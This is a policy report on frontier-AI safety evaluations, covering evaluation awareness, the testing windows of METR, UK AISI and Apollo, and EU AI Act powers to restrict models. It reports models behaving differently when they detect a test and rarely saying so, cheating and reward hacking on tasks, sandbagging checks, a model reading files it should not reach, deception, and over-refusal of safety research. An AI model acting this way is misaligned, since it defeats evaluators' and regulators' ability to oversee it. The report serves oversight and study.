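A model may also fail a dangerous task, or behave unusually well, because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It matters most in tests of deception and sabotage, where the evaluator wants to know what the model would do when it treats the situation as real.

Frontier models now recognise many tests and don't always say so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports UK AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An evaluator who relied on the model to disclose its suspicion would have missed most cases.

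Anthropic has also used interpretability tools to look for awareness of being tested in its models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, investigators judged that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that information, a regulator can't correct the audit's results for the effect.

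Some experiments do measure how a model's behaviour changes when it thinks it is being tested. In a project by Apollo Research and OpenAI, researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, and its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempted models to cheat and added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This work took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

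OpenAI's study *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared safety tests with real use, looking at how agents reacted to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable situations with real users. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its performance substantially, and a correct purpose had the opposite effect from a wrong one.

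These results may be compatible. The line that peralice added told the model what the benchmark measured as well as that it was a test, so it may have worked by revealing the purpose. If so, evaluators should worry more about what a model thinks a test is for than about whether it suspects one. They also can't assume that awareness of a test always makes a model look safer, because a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may ignore a warning it would respect in ordinary work.

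Evaluators with black-box access can reword a test and make it more realistic, but they can't tell whether the model recognises the test unless its output shows it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview's output showed awareness of being tested 0.8% of the time, while tools that read its internal activations found unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time. Researchers with even deeper access can suppress the internal pattern linked to recognising a test and check whether the model's behaviour changes. When Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased.

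Apollo Research sells evaluations of this kind, so it would benefit from deeper access. Its argument is still convincing for tests of deception, because an evaluator who sees only the outputs can't tell a model that is always honest from one that is honest only when it detects signs of a test. The argument is weaker for hacking, because a completed attack proves the ability whether or not the model detected those signs. Developers could also let evaluators turn the suppression on and off through an interface, without handing over the weights.

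White-box work adds time, since evaluators must run each test with and without their change to the model and confirm that the change hasn't simply damaged it. Even white-box tests can't answer some questions. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) says that developers should be able to show that training never rewarded a model for subverting them and that the model never tried to do so inside the company. Checking this requires training records and internal logs, which is another reason to have evaluators inside the company.

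### Staff, computing power and expertise

Evaluators with enough people can shorten a test by working on several parts at once. Stan counted 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit, while UK AISI, which also does a lot of research, has more than 100 technical staff. CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations is hard to compare with these staff numbers because it doesn't show how thorough each evaluation was.

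Suppose a full evaluation covers biology, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, and each area needs four people for 20 business days. The AI Office's unit could then evaluate two models at a time, or about 22 a year if its staff didn't also have to do other work, such as handling incidents and developers' reports. At the current pace, six leading labs would release about 45 models a year, so the unit could fully evaluate fewer than half of them.

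The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has faced the same limit with a larger team. It studied about 30 systems in two years, or about one every 24 days, which is a third of the current pace of releases. It could reasonably skip many minor updates, but it would first have to check that they are minor.

Hiring more people helps only if they have the right skills, since a specialist in network attacks can't judge whether a model's laboratory instructions would work. The Code suggests qualifications such as a doctorate, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years of relevant experience. Some work requires access to secret information about weapons or attackers. Security vetting can take months, so an authority needs cleared specialists before an emergency.

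Outside experts can fill some gaps, but finding them takes time too. In the Code's example, a developer looks for an independent evaluator through a public call open for 20 business days, as long as the evaluation itself. A standing list of vetted experts with agreed contracts and rates could shorten the search to a few days. Those experts would need some paid work between emergencies, or many would be busy when the authority called.

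Computing power is a growing part of the cost. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that rising compute costs and the pace of development were straining evaluators just as models were becoming harder to measure. AISI found that performance on its cyber ranges would probably have kept improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for the newest models. A fair test of each new model may therefore need a larger budget than the last. The Code requires developers to provide adequate compute for evaluations under it, which is a sensible way to stop small evaluators from settling for too few runs. A government evaluator that acts independently needs its own money or an agreement for free access.

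Ready-made task suites save the most time, as long as they are hard enough. UK AISI had released Inspect, its free software for building and running evaluations, and in June 2026 it released more of the software behind its tests. Other evaluators can use these tools instead of spending weeks building their own, but they still need tasks that are hard enough. UK AISI's set of shorter cyber tasks had only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and by May, Mythos Preview was solving all six every time. An authority that had planned its next evaluation around those six would have had to build harder tasks first.

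### What automation can and can't speed up

Software can already run thousands of attempts overnight, grade many of the answers and search transcripts for suspicious behaviour. AI agents can also try out prompts and scaffolds, which should make elicitation much faster. If automation cut the time for elicitation, runs and transcript checks by three-quarters, these steps would fall from 13 days to about three in the 20-day schedule, and the whole evaluation would take about ten. Setup, interpretation and the report would then take up most of the time, and speeding up the other steps further could save at most about three days.

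Evaluators also need to check their automated monitors. The AI Security Institute revised its monitor for detecting cheating several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cases people had found by hand. The monitor could still miss cases, so the institute treated the monitor's counts as minimums. Evaluators can reuse such a monitor, but a new model may cheat in ways the old examples don't cover. People should therefore read a random sample of the transcripts the monitor has cleared, as well as those it has flagged.

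Relying on models' written reasoning may become riskier. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. If transcripts show less of models' thinking, faster reading will mostly get evaluators through incomplete evidence sooner, and they will have to spend some of the time saved on white-box tests.

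Automation does little to speed up trials with human participants, because people still need time to learn a laboratory technique. It also can't replace the human baselines needed to interpret results on long tasks. UK AISI had only a few measured human times for its six longest cyber tasks. Timing three experts on a 40-hour task would take each of them a full working week, and the evaluator has to find and pay them first. Finding and timing experts doesn't require access to the new model, so evaluators can do it months before a warning arrives.

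## What evaluators have delivered in the time they were given

Preparing tests in advance matters because evaluators rarely get the 20 business days that the EU Code suggests. Developers don't always publish how long outside evaluators had with a model, but the known periods were often about a week. Some evaluators still produced useful results in that time, mostly with tests they had already built. One evaluator decided that it couldn't give a reliable answer.

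### The published windows

The table covers evaluations since August 2025 whose dates or length are public. The details for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's *System Card* for each model (2025 and 2026). METR published a dated log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. miclchen's list, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, quotes the original reports on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.5. The dates for these three models are less certain because Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the research for the list and a person checked only parts of it.

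| Model and release | Evaluator | Time with the model | What it did or found | Limits and later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Access from 10 July; three weeks of work | Modest further progress was unlikely to create a serious risk of losing control | Relied partly on OpenAI's unverified assurances |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week | UK AISI ran open-ended tests for misalignment | Early version; Anthropic acknowledged "fairly short notice" |
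| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 4 November to a draft report on 14 November | Low-risk improvement, in line with the trend | A possible bug made METR collect new results |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days from 13 November | No sabotage of safety research | Few scenarios; the released version behaved slightly differently |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | No sabotage; far fewer refusals to help with safety research | Could miss rare or well-hidden sabotage |
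| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | Versions received on 24 and 26 January | No formal assessment | The model often said it was being tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week | Tested whether the model could help biology experts in a national security context | Anthropic's description of the exercise gives no result |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 2–9 April | Ran its biology and biosecurity tests | Tested two pre-release versions |

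METR may have had GPT-5 for exactly 20 business days, if its access lasted until the release. No other window in the table is close to that length, and UK AISI's three days with Opus 4.6 were 15% of it. Earlier in 2025, METR had about a week each with GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two to three weeks with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In 2024, the known windows ranged from METR's six days with o1-preview to the roughly two and a half months that OpenAI's outside testers had with versions of GPT-4o before its launch. The shortest window is one of the most recent, but the windows have not shortened steadily.

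Since June 2026, developers and evaluators have described some outside tests without saying how long they took. METR (2026) listed the versions of GPT-5.6 Sol that it received but gave no dates. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that METR's tests agreed with Anthropic's view of the model's research abilities, but doesn't say how long the tests took. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 does the same. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release.

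METR now also publishes fewer separate reports on new models. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine from 2025 and two from 2026. METR has moved some of its effort to broader reviews of companies' risks, and some of its findings appear in developers' system cards. Outsiders therefore have less information than a year ago about how long a particular test took.

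The published windows may not be typical. Evaluators have a reason to mention very short windows, because these explain weak results, and developers have a reason to mention generous ones, so the bias could go either way. miclchen also warns that evaluators given access seven days before a launch may spend part of that time waiting for a working version or for answers from the developer.

METR's log shows, for example, that its two-week evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max included at most one week of usable testing on the final model. METR received the model on 4 November and a second version on 7 November. OpenAI confirmed on 11 November that the second version was final, and warned METR the next day that a bug might have affected the results. The results in METR's report date from after that warning, except where the report clearly refers to the earlier version. METR sent OpenAI a draft on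 14 November and published the report on 19 November.

Differences between the tested and released versions can be small. Anthropic found that the released Opus 4.5 refused slightly fewer harmless requests than the version UK AISI had tested, and somewhat more often mentioned being tested. Anthropic saw no significant change in behaviour related to sabotage. The public has to rely on the developer's assessment here, whereas for Opus 4.6, UK AISI itself later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model.

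### METR's three weeks with GPT-5

METR examined whether GPT-5, or slightly better models, could lead to a catastrophic loss of human control. It concentrated on whether they could speed up AI research more than tenfold or carry out "rogue replication", in which an AI system obtains the money and computers it needs to run independently and avoids being shut down.

On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, far below what METR thought either danger would require. But a model that deliberately did badly would also get a low score. METR used its extra time and information to check for this in two ways.

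METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. It also uncovered many cases of cheating. An evaluator who saw only the model's final answers would have found it much harder to tell whether a failure was deliberate.

METR also sent OpenAI a list of questions about things it couldn't observe. OpenAI's answers about GPT-5 made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. Three months later, METR used a version of the list for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, asking, among other things, whether training had encouraged the model to hide its reasoning and whether OpenAI knew of tools that would greatly improve the model's performance. METR did not independently verify OpenAI's answers about this later model and assumed they were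 true when drawing its conclusions.

METR also concluded from this evidence that further progress no larger than the step from o3 to GPT-5 was unlikely to create either danger, provided the new model had no risky changes in its design or in what it could access. When GPT-5.1-Codex-Max arrived in November, METR could therefore focus on whether it was one of these modest steps. It measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and concluded that it was. The earlier work is probably much of the reason METR could draft the second report in 11 days.

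However, conclusions about future models can become outdated quickly. In November 2025, METR projected that OpenAI's models would, in the worst case, reach a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, although this was on a revised set of tasks and the forecast covered only OpenAI's models.

Reviewing a model's written reasoning can also miss plans to underperform. METR's GPT-5-based monitor caught 79% of artificial examples of such plans. A model that was trying to hide its plans could well escape detection more often. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had time to look at only 81 transcripts with visible reasoning.

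OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had an informal understanding that these reviewers would check only for confidential information, and METR didn't change any conclusions at their request. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information, so METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The same conditions applied to GPT-5.6 Sol.

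METR couldn't obtain a reliable measurement of that model in June 2026, even though OpenAI gave it the final version, a version without the usual safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
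|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure, the standard method | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counted it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to more than 16 months of progress at the current pace. Seven months earlier, the same choice had changed the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by a factor of only 1.4. METR considered none of the three new figures robust, but still concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI had shared.

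Another week with the same tasks probably wouldn't have helped METR much, because they were too easy to cheat on. METR could have built more cheat-resistant tasks before the model arrived.

### Apollo Research's missing verdict on Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday, 24 January 2026, and a second version the following Monday. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, so Apollo had at most eight working days with the second version before launch day. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that the real testing period was shorter than the dates suggest.

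Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model's output often included statements that it was being tested. These were so frequent that Apollo expected to learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would take significant time to develop. Apollo gave no formal assessment. Anthropic published a summary it wrote with Apollo, in which they made clear that the tests were not evidence for or against the model's alignment.

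Apollo was right to withhold a verdict. It could truthfully have said that it had found nothing alarming, but many readers would have taken that as approval. Anthropic still had no usable opinion from a firm that specialises in testing models for deception, and it released Opus 4.6 on schedule, as far as the public record shows. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decided which safeguards were required, using the company's own tests and other outside evidence.

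A standard window of 20 business days might not have changed this. New tests for deception can take six weeks to three months to design and check, so Apollo would have had to start before Anthropic finished the model. Deeper access might have saved some of that time by letting Apollo run its existing scenarios with the model's recognition of tests suppressed, as Anthropic did. Apollo could have learned more from that than from a few extra days of ordinary testing.

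UK AISI did reach conclusions about Opus 4.6 in three working days. In its scenarios, the model mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions. The contrast with Apollo's experience suggests that the frequency of such mentions depends heavily on the test. By November, UK AISI had built a test setup for coding agents whose harmless tasks models had difficulty distinguishing from real use. It could presumably reuse much of this work in February.

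When UK AISI showed Opus 4.6 a single interaction and asked about it, the model recognised it as a test 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. UK AISI acknowledged that this complicated its results.

UK AISI's reports also show why evaluators should rerun older models. In November, it found that Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in at least 26.5% of interactions. In February, the figure was 11.4%. Anthropic had released the model months earlier, so the change probably came from the tests. If UK AISI had compared its new result for Opus 4.6 with the old figure for Sonnet 4.5, it would have greatly exaggerated the drop between the two models. Rerunning older models takes extra computing power but little of the evaluation window, because evaluators don't need special access to them.

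### UK AISI's confirmation of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from the public, saying its hacking skills made it too dangerous to release. Outsiders had difficulty judging this claim because few of them could try the model, and a company can attract a lot of attention by describing its product as too dangerous to sell.

UK AISI published its findings within a week of the announcement. By 14 April, *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) had discussed them as independent support for Anthropic's claims. The tests probably took longer than a week, though. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that UK AISI had early access to the model, so testing could have begun before the announcement.

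AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The model was also the first to finish The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a corporate network. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16. The institute could make this comparison quickly because it had tracked models' hacking skills since 2023 and had already tested the earlier models.

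AISI concluded from this that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself, once someone had given it access. It didn't claim that the model could defeat a well-defended target, since the simulated networks had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. This limited conclusion was still useful because many organisations have weak defences. The institute advised them to install security updates, control access and keep thorough logs, which they could do without knowing exactly how capable the model was.

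The negative finding didn't hold for as long. The first version failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. The institute cautioned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at such attacks, since it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) describes the newer version's success, which the institute reported on 13 May. The original result may have been correct for the original version, but a power company could have relied on it for only about a month before it was out of date.

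### How much a short evaluation is worth

Outside evaluators can produce useful findings in short windows, even though Apollo did not reach a verdict in its own. UK AISI confirmed an important hacking ability soon after Anthropic announced it. In three days with Opus 4.6, it also found that the model refused 26% of safety research tasks, down from about 60% for two earlier models. Anthropic's own tests supported this finding, which matters because a model that refuses to help study deception or sabotage hinders work to make later models safer.

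Evaluators can also notice problems they weren't looking for. While testing Mythos 5.1, an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it shouldn't have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

None of these evaluations could show that a danger was absent. UK AISI's summary in the system card listed several ways Opus 4.6 could have passed the institute's tests and still sabotage research later. The model might do so extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident nobody would catch it. The institute had also tried only a limited number of scenarios, all concerning safety research. It had no evidence that the model would behave this way, but its tests couldn't rule this out.

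More time would reduce some of these gaps, though developers with much longer access struggle with them too. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research that the tests could no longer rule out a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed the model could replace a junior researcher. Their experience as users makes their opinions useful, but they also worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

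Anthropic was also short of time, and its staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to repair the software testing it and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own evaluation this way, but considered the risk small because it had found no sign that the model had dangerous goals. A brief outside evaluation gives some protection against such influence if the evaluators use separate software. Even when rushed, they shouldn't let the model under test grade itself. METR avoided this with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by using the older GPT-5 as its monitor, although two models from one company may share some weaknesses.

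METR describes a harder problem for future evaluations. It found the open misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected it and told METR about the incidents. If the next model misbehaves much less, OpenAI may have fixed the problem, or the model may have learned to avoid detection. METR considers it impossible to tell which in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems. A 60-day window with the same access wouldn't solve this.

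A short window limits what an evaluation can cover, but it doesn't weaken proof that a model has a dangerous ability. When evaluators publish a reassuring result, they should include the test dates, the model version and the number of attempts, so that a regulator can see whether "no sabotage found" refers to 50 runs or 5,000.

### Whether outside findings have changed a release

None of the evaluations in the table is known to have delayed a launch. Several supported what the developer already believed, so they gave it no reason to wait. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview before UK AISI published anything, and the institute's report mainly showed others that the restriction was reasonable.

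The best-known warning from an evaluator became public in May 2025, when Anthropic disclosed that Apollo Research had advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 because of how readily it deceived people. Anthropic released a later version instead, and attributed much of the behaviour to a fault that it had since reduced. It is hard to know how much Apollo's advice contributed to the early version not being released, because Anthropic had also found problems with that version.

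Outside testing more often affects safeguards. Outside testers searched for ways around GPT-5.6's protections, and OpenAI says that when someone reports a jailbreak, its staff reproduce it, fix it and test again. This may make the released product safer without delaying the launch. A request to fix safeguards is also much easier for a developer to accept than a request to retrain the model, since improving a classifier may take days while retraining can take weeks.

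Evaluators' findings can also influence a company's risk assessment. Anthropic says that outside evaluators' input contributes to its launch decisions. For Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, and then released the model. OpenAI chose a phased release for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in its announcement it attributed this to the model's greater abilities and the limits of benchmarks. The White House had also asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, so there is little basis for crediting evaluators with the phased release.

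Results that arrive just before a release are less likely to delay it. METR shared its preliminary findings on GPT-5 six days before the release. UK AISI finished testing Opus 4.5 about four days before that launch, and two of those days were a weekend. So close to a launch, a company has usually prepared its announcement and told its customers what to expect, and a serious finding would force it to cancel at the last minute. SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 ended two weeks before release, which gave OpenAI more time to respond. A developer that wants to act on outside findings should schedule tests to end at least two weeks before release, even if evaluators then have to repeat a few of them on the final version.

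Some effects of outside evaluations may never become public. A company can delay a launch without having announced a date, and a confidentiality agreement may stop the evaluator from explaining the delay, so evaluators may have had more influence than the public record shows. Developers could settle the question by stating in each system card what outside evaluators recommended and how the company responded.

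## What EU law requires before a model can be restricted

If a developer releases a model despite a worrying result, only a public authority can overrule the developer. In the EU that authority is the Commission, acting through the AI Office. The AI Act does not generally require approval before release, whereas a company with a new medicine must convince European regulators that it is safe and effective before selling it. The Commission therefore has to build a case for restricting a frontier model after its release, and the model normally stays available in the meantime.

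Some AI products need an outside check before sale. According to the European Commission's *Article 75* page, the AI Office is responsible for such checks on certain high-risk systems when the same company made both the system and the underlying model. These checks cover the product and don't give the AI Office a veto over the model.

### The measures and their conditions

The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three things the Commission can request "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as technical documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU. It can ask for mitigation measures, such as stronger safeguards. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Withdrawal and recall have much the same effect for a model that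 runs on the developer's own computers, since the developer can cut off European users. If the developer has published the weights, a recall can't retrieve the copies other people have downloaded.

The European Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request, but it must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission's *Article 101* page lists the maximum fine as 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

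A fine doesn't take a model off the market, and a company might decide to pay it and stay. Daily penalties would put more pressure on the company. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) points out that the AI Act mentions periodic penalty payments for model developers but gives no grounds, procedure or maximum for them. The final implementing regulation doesn't fill this gap, because it mentions these payments only in its rules on time limits.

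| Measure | What the Commission needs | Minimum time for the developer to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Binding commitments | An offer from the developer of a model with systemic risk | None |
| Request to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | The request is necessary and appropriate | 10 working days, unless urgent |
| Request for mitigation | The same, plus a serious and substantiated concern arising from an evaluation | 10 working days, unless urgent |
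| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall | The request is necessary and appropriate | 10 working days, unless urgent |
| Interim measure | Urgency, a risk of serious damage and a prima facie infringement | Probably 10 working days, unless there is no time for a hearing |
| Fine | An intentional or negligent breach | 21 days |

The Commission doesn't have to work through these measures in order. It will often prefer to start with a structured dialogue, in which the developer of a model with systemic risk can offer to reduce the risk. The Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This is probably the quickest route to a binding result, because the Commission doesn't have to prove an infringement and the developer has little reason to sue over its own proposal. Structured dialogue works best when both sides agree on the problem. A developer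 that disagrees can offer weak commitments and use the talks to gain time.

Commitments are also hard to enforce because Article 101 doesn't specifically list breaking one as a ground for a fine. The European Commission can instead reopen closed proceedings under its Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 if a developer breaks its commitments, the earlier decision relied on misleading information, or the model's systemic risks change significantly. To avoid reopening proceedings, the Commission could accept only commitments that it can check easily, such as limiting a feature to vetted users from a fixed date.

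### When a concern is serious and substantiated

The phrase "serious and substantiated concern" applies only to requests for mitigation. The concern must be about a systemic risk at EU level and arise from an Article 92 evaluation by the AI Office or by experts the Commission has appointed. An alarming report from UK AISI is therefore not enough by itself to justify such a request. The AI Office can still use the report to decide what to test, and may need to repeat only the few most important runs.

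The AI Act doesn't say how strong the evidence has to be. "Substantiated" presumably requires more than a plausible theory, but "concern" suggests less than proof that harm will happen. The European Commission's powers under Article 92 also depend on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires a significant impact on the EU market and harm that can spread at scale. If a test showed that a model can take over a company network, the Commission would also need some evidence that attackers could use that ability, such as weak safeguards or plans to put the model on general sale soon. The same test result would cause less concern if only a few vetted security teams had access to the model.

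Read literally, this test doesn't apply to the most drastic requests, so the Commission needs an evaluation to ask for a better filter but not to ask for a recall. A court would be unlikely to let the Commission use that difference to request a recall on weak evidence, since such a recall could hardly be "necessary and appropriate". The literal reading could still help in an emergency. If a model were already helping people attack hospitals, the Commission could request its withdrawal based on incident reports, without first spending weeks on tests.

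Developers could argue that a restriction also requires an infringement. Recital 164, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page, describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as ways of enforcing developers' obligations. But recitals help courts interpret a law and don't create rules, and Article 93 doesn't mention infringement. The Commission probably has the better argument, though its case would be stronger if it could show both an infringement and a danger.

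### Interim measures

Article 5(3) of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 lets the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures against a developer, including keeping a model off the market. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) page, eight days after the AI Office's main powers took effect.

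The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The damage doesn't have to have happened yet. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding that the developer has infringed the Act, which means the evidence so far points to a breach, though the developer may later disprove it.

Suppose a developer's own tests show that its new model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon, and an employee sends the results to the AI Office three days before launch. If the developer has also skipped the safeguards its framework requires, the Commission could plausibly meet every condition. It would need to check that the documents were genuine and explain why a normal procedure would take too long, but it would not need to finish its own evaluation.

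The Commission can take interim measures only before it opens formal proceedings that could lead to a fine. Uuk called this limit arbitrary because the most serious evidence may emerge after an investigation has begun. Uuk also wanted the text to confirm that interim measures can cover models already on the market. The Commission made neither change. The word "including" leaves room for measures against released models, but the timing limit is explicit. The Commission therefore has a reason to delay opening proceedings while an emergency is still possible.

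Article 101 also does not list disobeying an interim measure as a ground for a fine. The Commission could still fine the developer for the underlying infringement if it eventually proved one. Most large companies would probably obey an order to avoid bad publicity and the risk of a worse outcome later, but an emergency order should still have a clear penalty of its own.

### When the developer has followed the rules

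A dangerous ability in a model does not in itself infringe the AI Act. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A developer can do all this conscientiously and still release a model that turns out to be dangerous.

In most such cases an infringement would appear fairly soon. If outside researchers find a way around the safeguards of a model that can help design pathogens, the developer has to respond, because its duty to reduce systemic risks doesn't end at launch. The Commission may have no reason to intervene if the developer fixes the flaw within days, but a refusal to fix it is good evidence of a breach.

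The harder case is a disagreement about how much risk is acceptable. Developers define this in their own frameworks, often vaguely. A developer could agree with the AI Office on every test result and still argue that the remaining risk meets its own published criteria. The Commission would then have to show that those criteria fall short of what the Act requires, which would be difficult to do in a few days. Requesting mitigation would be easier because Article 93 doesn't require an infringement for it, but the Commission would first have to complete an evaluation.

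The Commission would have a much stronger basis for restricting a model if it relied on a breach connected to the danger, such as a missing risk assessment, rather than a minor breach, such as a late notification. Article 5(3) doesn't expressly require the infringement to have caused the danger. But a court would probably ask why a paperwork error justified taking a product off the market, and the developer could quickly correct the error.

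The Act's exclusion of research models is also a problem here, because a developer could argue that it can't have broken the rules for a model it hasn't launched. The Commission could reasonably reply that a power to prevent a model from being made available would make little sense if it began only after release. Its July 2025 guidelines also treat a model's life cycle as starting with its main training run. But if the company never intends to sell the model, an order to keep it off the market wouldn't restrict its internal use.

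### Whether the Commission could create this power itself

An implementing act is a set of detailed rules that the Commission adopts to apply a law passed by Parliament and the Council. It can't add powers the law doesn't give. When Article 5(3) was still a draft, two interest groups commented publicly on whether it respected that limit.

CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) opposes the provision on interim measures, arguing that EU law provides for such measures only against AI systems. CCIA Europe, a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, asked the Commission to delete the provision, or at least to require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk and give developers a hearing. It also warned that blocking a model could disrupt many products built on it and might be technically unworkable for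 open models.

Uuk supported the provision, calling it a clarification that fits the precautionary principle and lets the Commission act before harm spreads to the businesses and people who use a model. This is a good reason for the power to exist, but it doesn't show the Commission was entitled to create it.

Past judgments support both sides. In Parliament v Commission (C-65/13, 2014), the Court of Justice held that an implementing act may add detail to a law but may not supplement or amend it. The Commission cited Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the AI Act as the basis for its regulation. These articles let it set rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine, but neither mentions stopping a model. By contrast, Parliament and the Council wrote the Commission's interim powers over online platforms directly into the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

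However, the Court of Justice decided in Camera Care, a 1980 competition case, that the Commission could order interim measures although the regulation it was applying didn't mention them. The court reasoned that the Commission's power to end an infringement could otherwise come too late to be of use. The AI Act similarly lets the Commission request a model's withdrawal, so a court might infer that the Commission can also order interim measures under that Act.

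The objection seems strong enough that the Commission shouldn't rely on Article 5(3) alone. It could request a restriction under Article 93 and use the exception for urgent cases to skip the prior hearing. This would be almost as fast, and the power would come from the AI Act itself. The Commission would also have a clear ground to fine a developer that refused, and a formal order would be harder to mistake for an invitation to negotiate.

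### Reasons, hearings and access to the file

Article 94 gives model developers the procedural rights in Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the EU's general law on checking products. An authority that takes a measure must notify the developer without delay, state the exact grounds and explain how to challenge the decision. Before deciding, it must normally give the developer at least 10 working days to comment.

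The authority can skip that hearing if the matter is too urgent, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. In an emergency, the Commission could lawfully decide within a day and hear the developer afterwards. CCIA Europe complained that Article 5(3) provides no right to be heard, but the right probably still applies under Article 94, since an implementing act can't take away rights that the AI Act grants.

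The longer an authority has had evidence of a danger, the harder it is to claim that there is no time for a hearing. That claim can be reasonable two days after the authority learns of the danger, but after two months the company will ask why the authority couldn't have spared two weeks. The AI Office should therefore record when each piece of evidence arrived and invite comments as soon as it seriously considers a restriction. The 10 working days for comments can then run while testing continues, although the Office may need to invite comments again if later results change the case.

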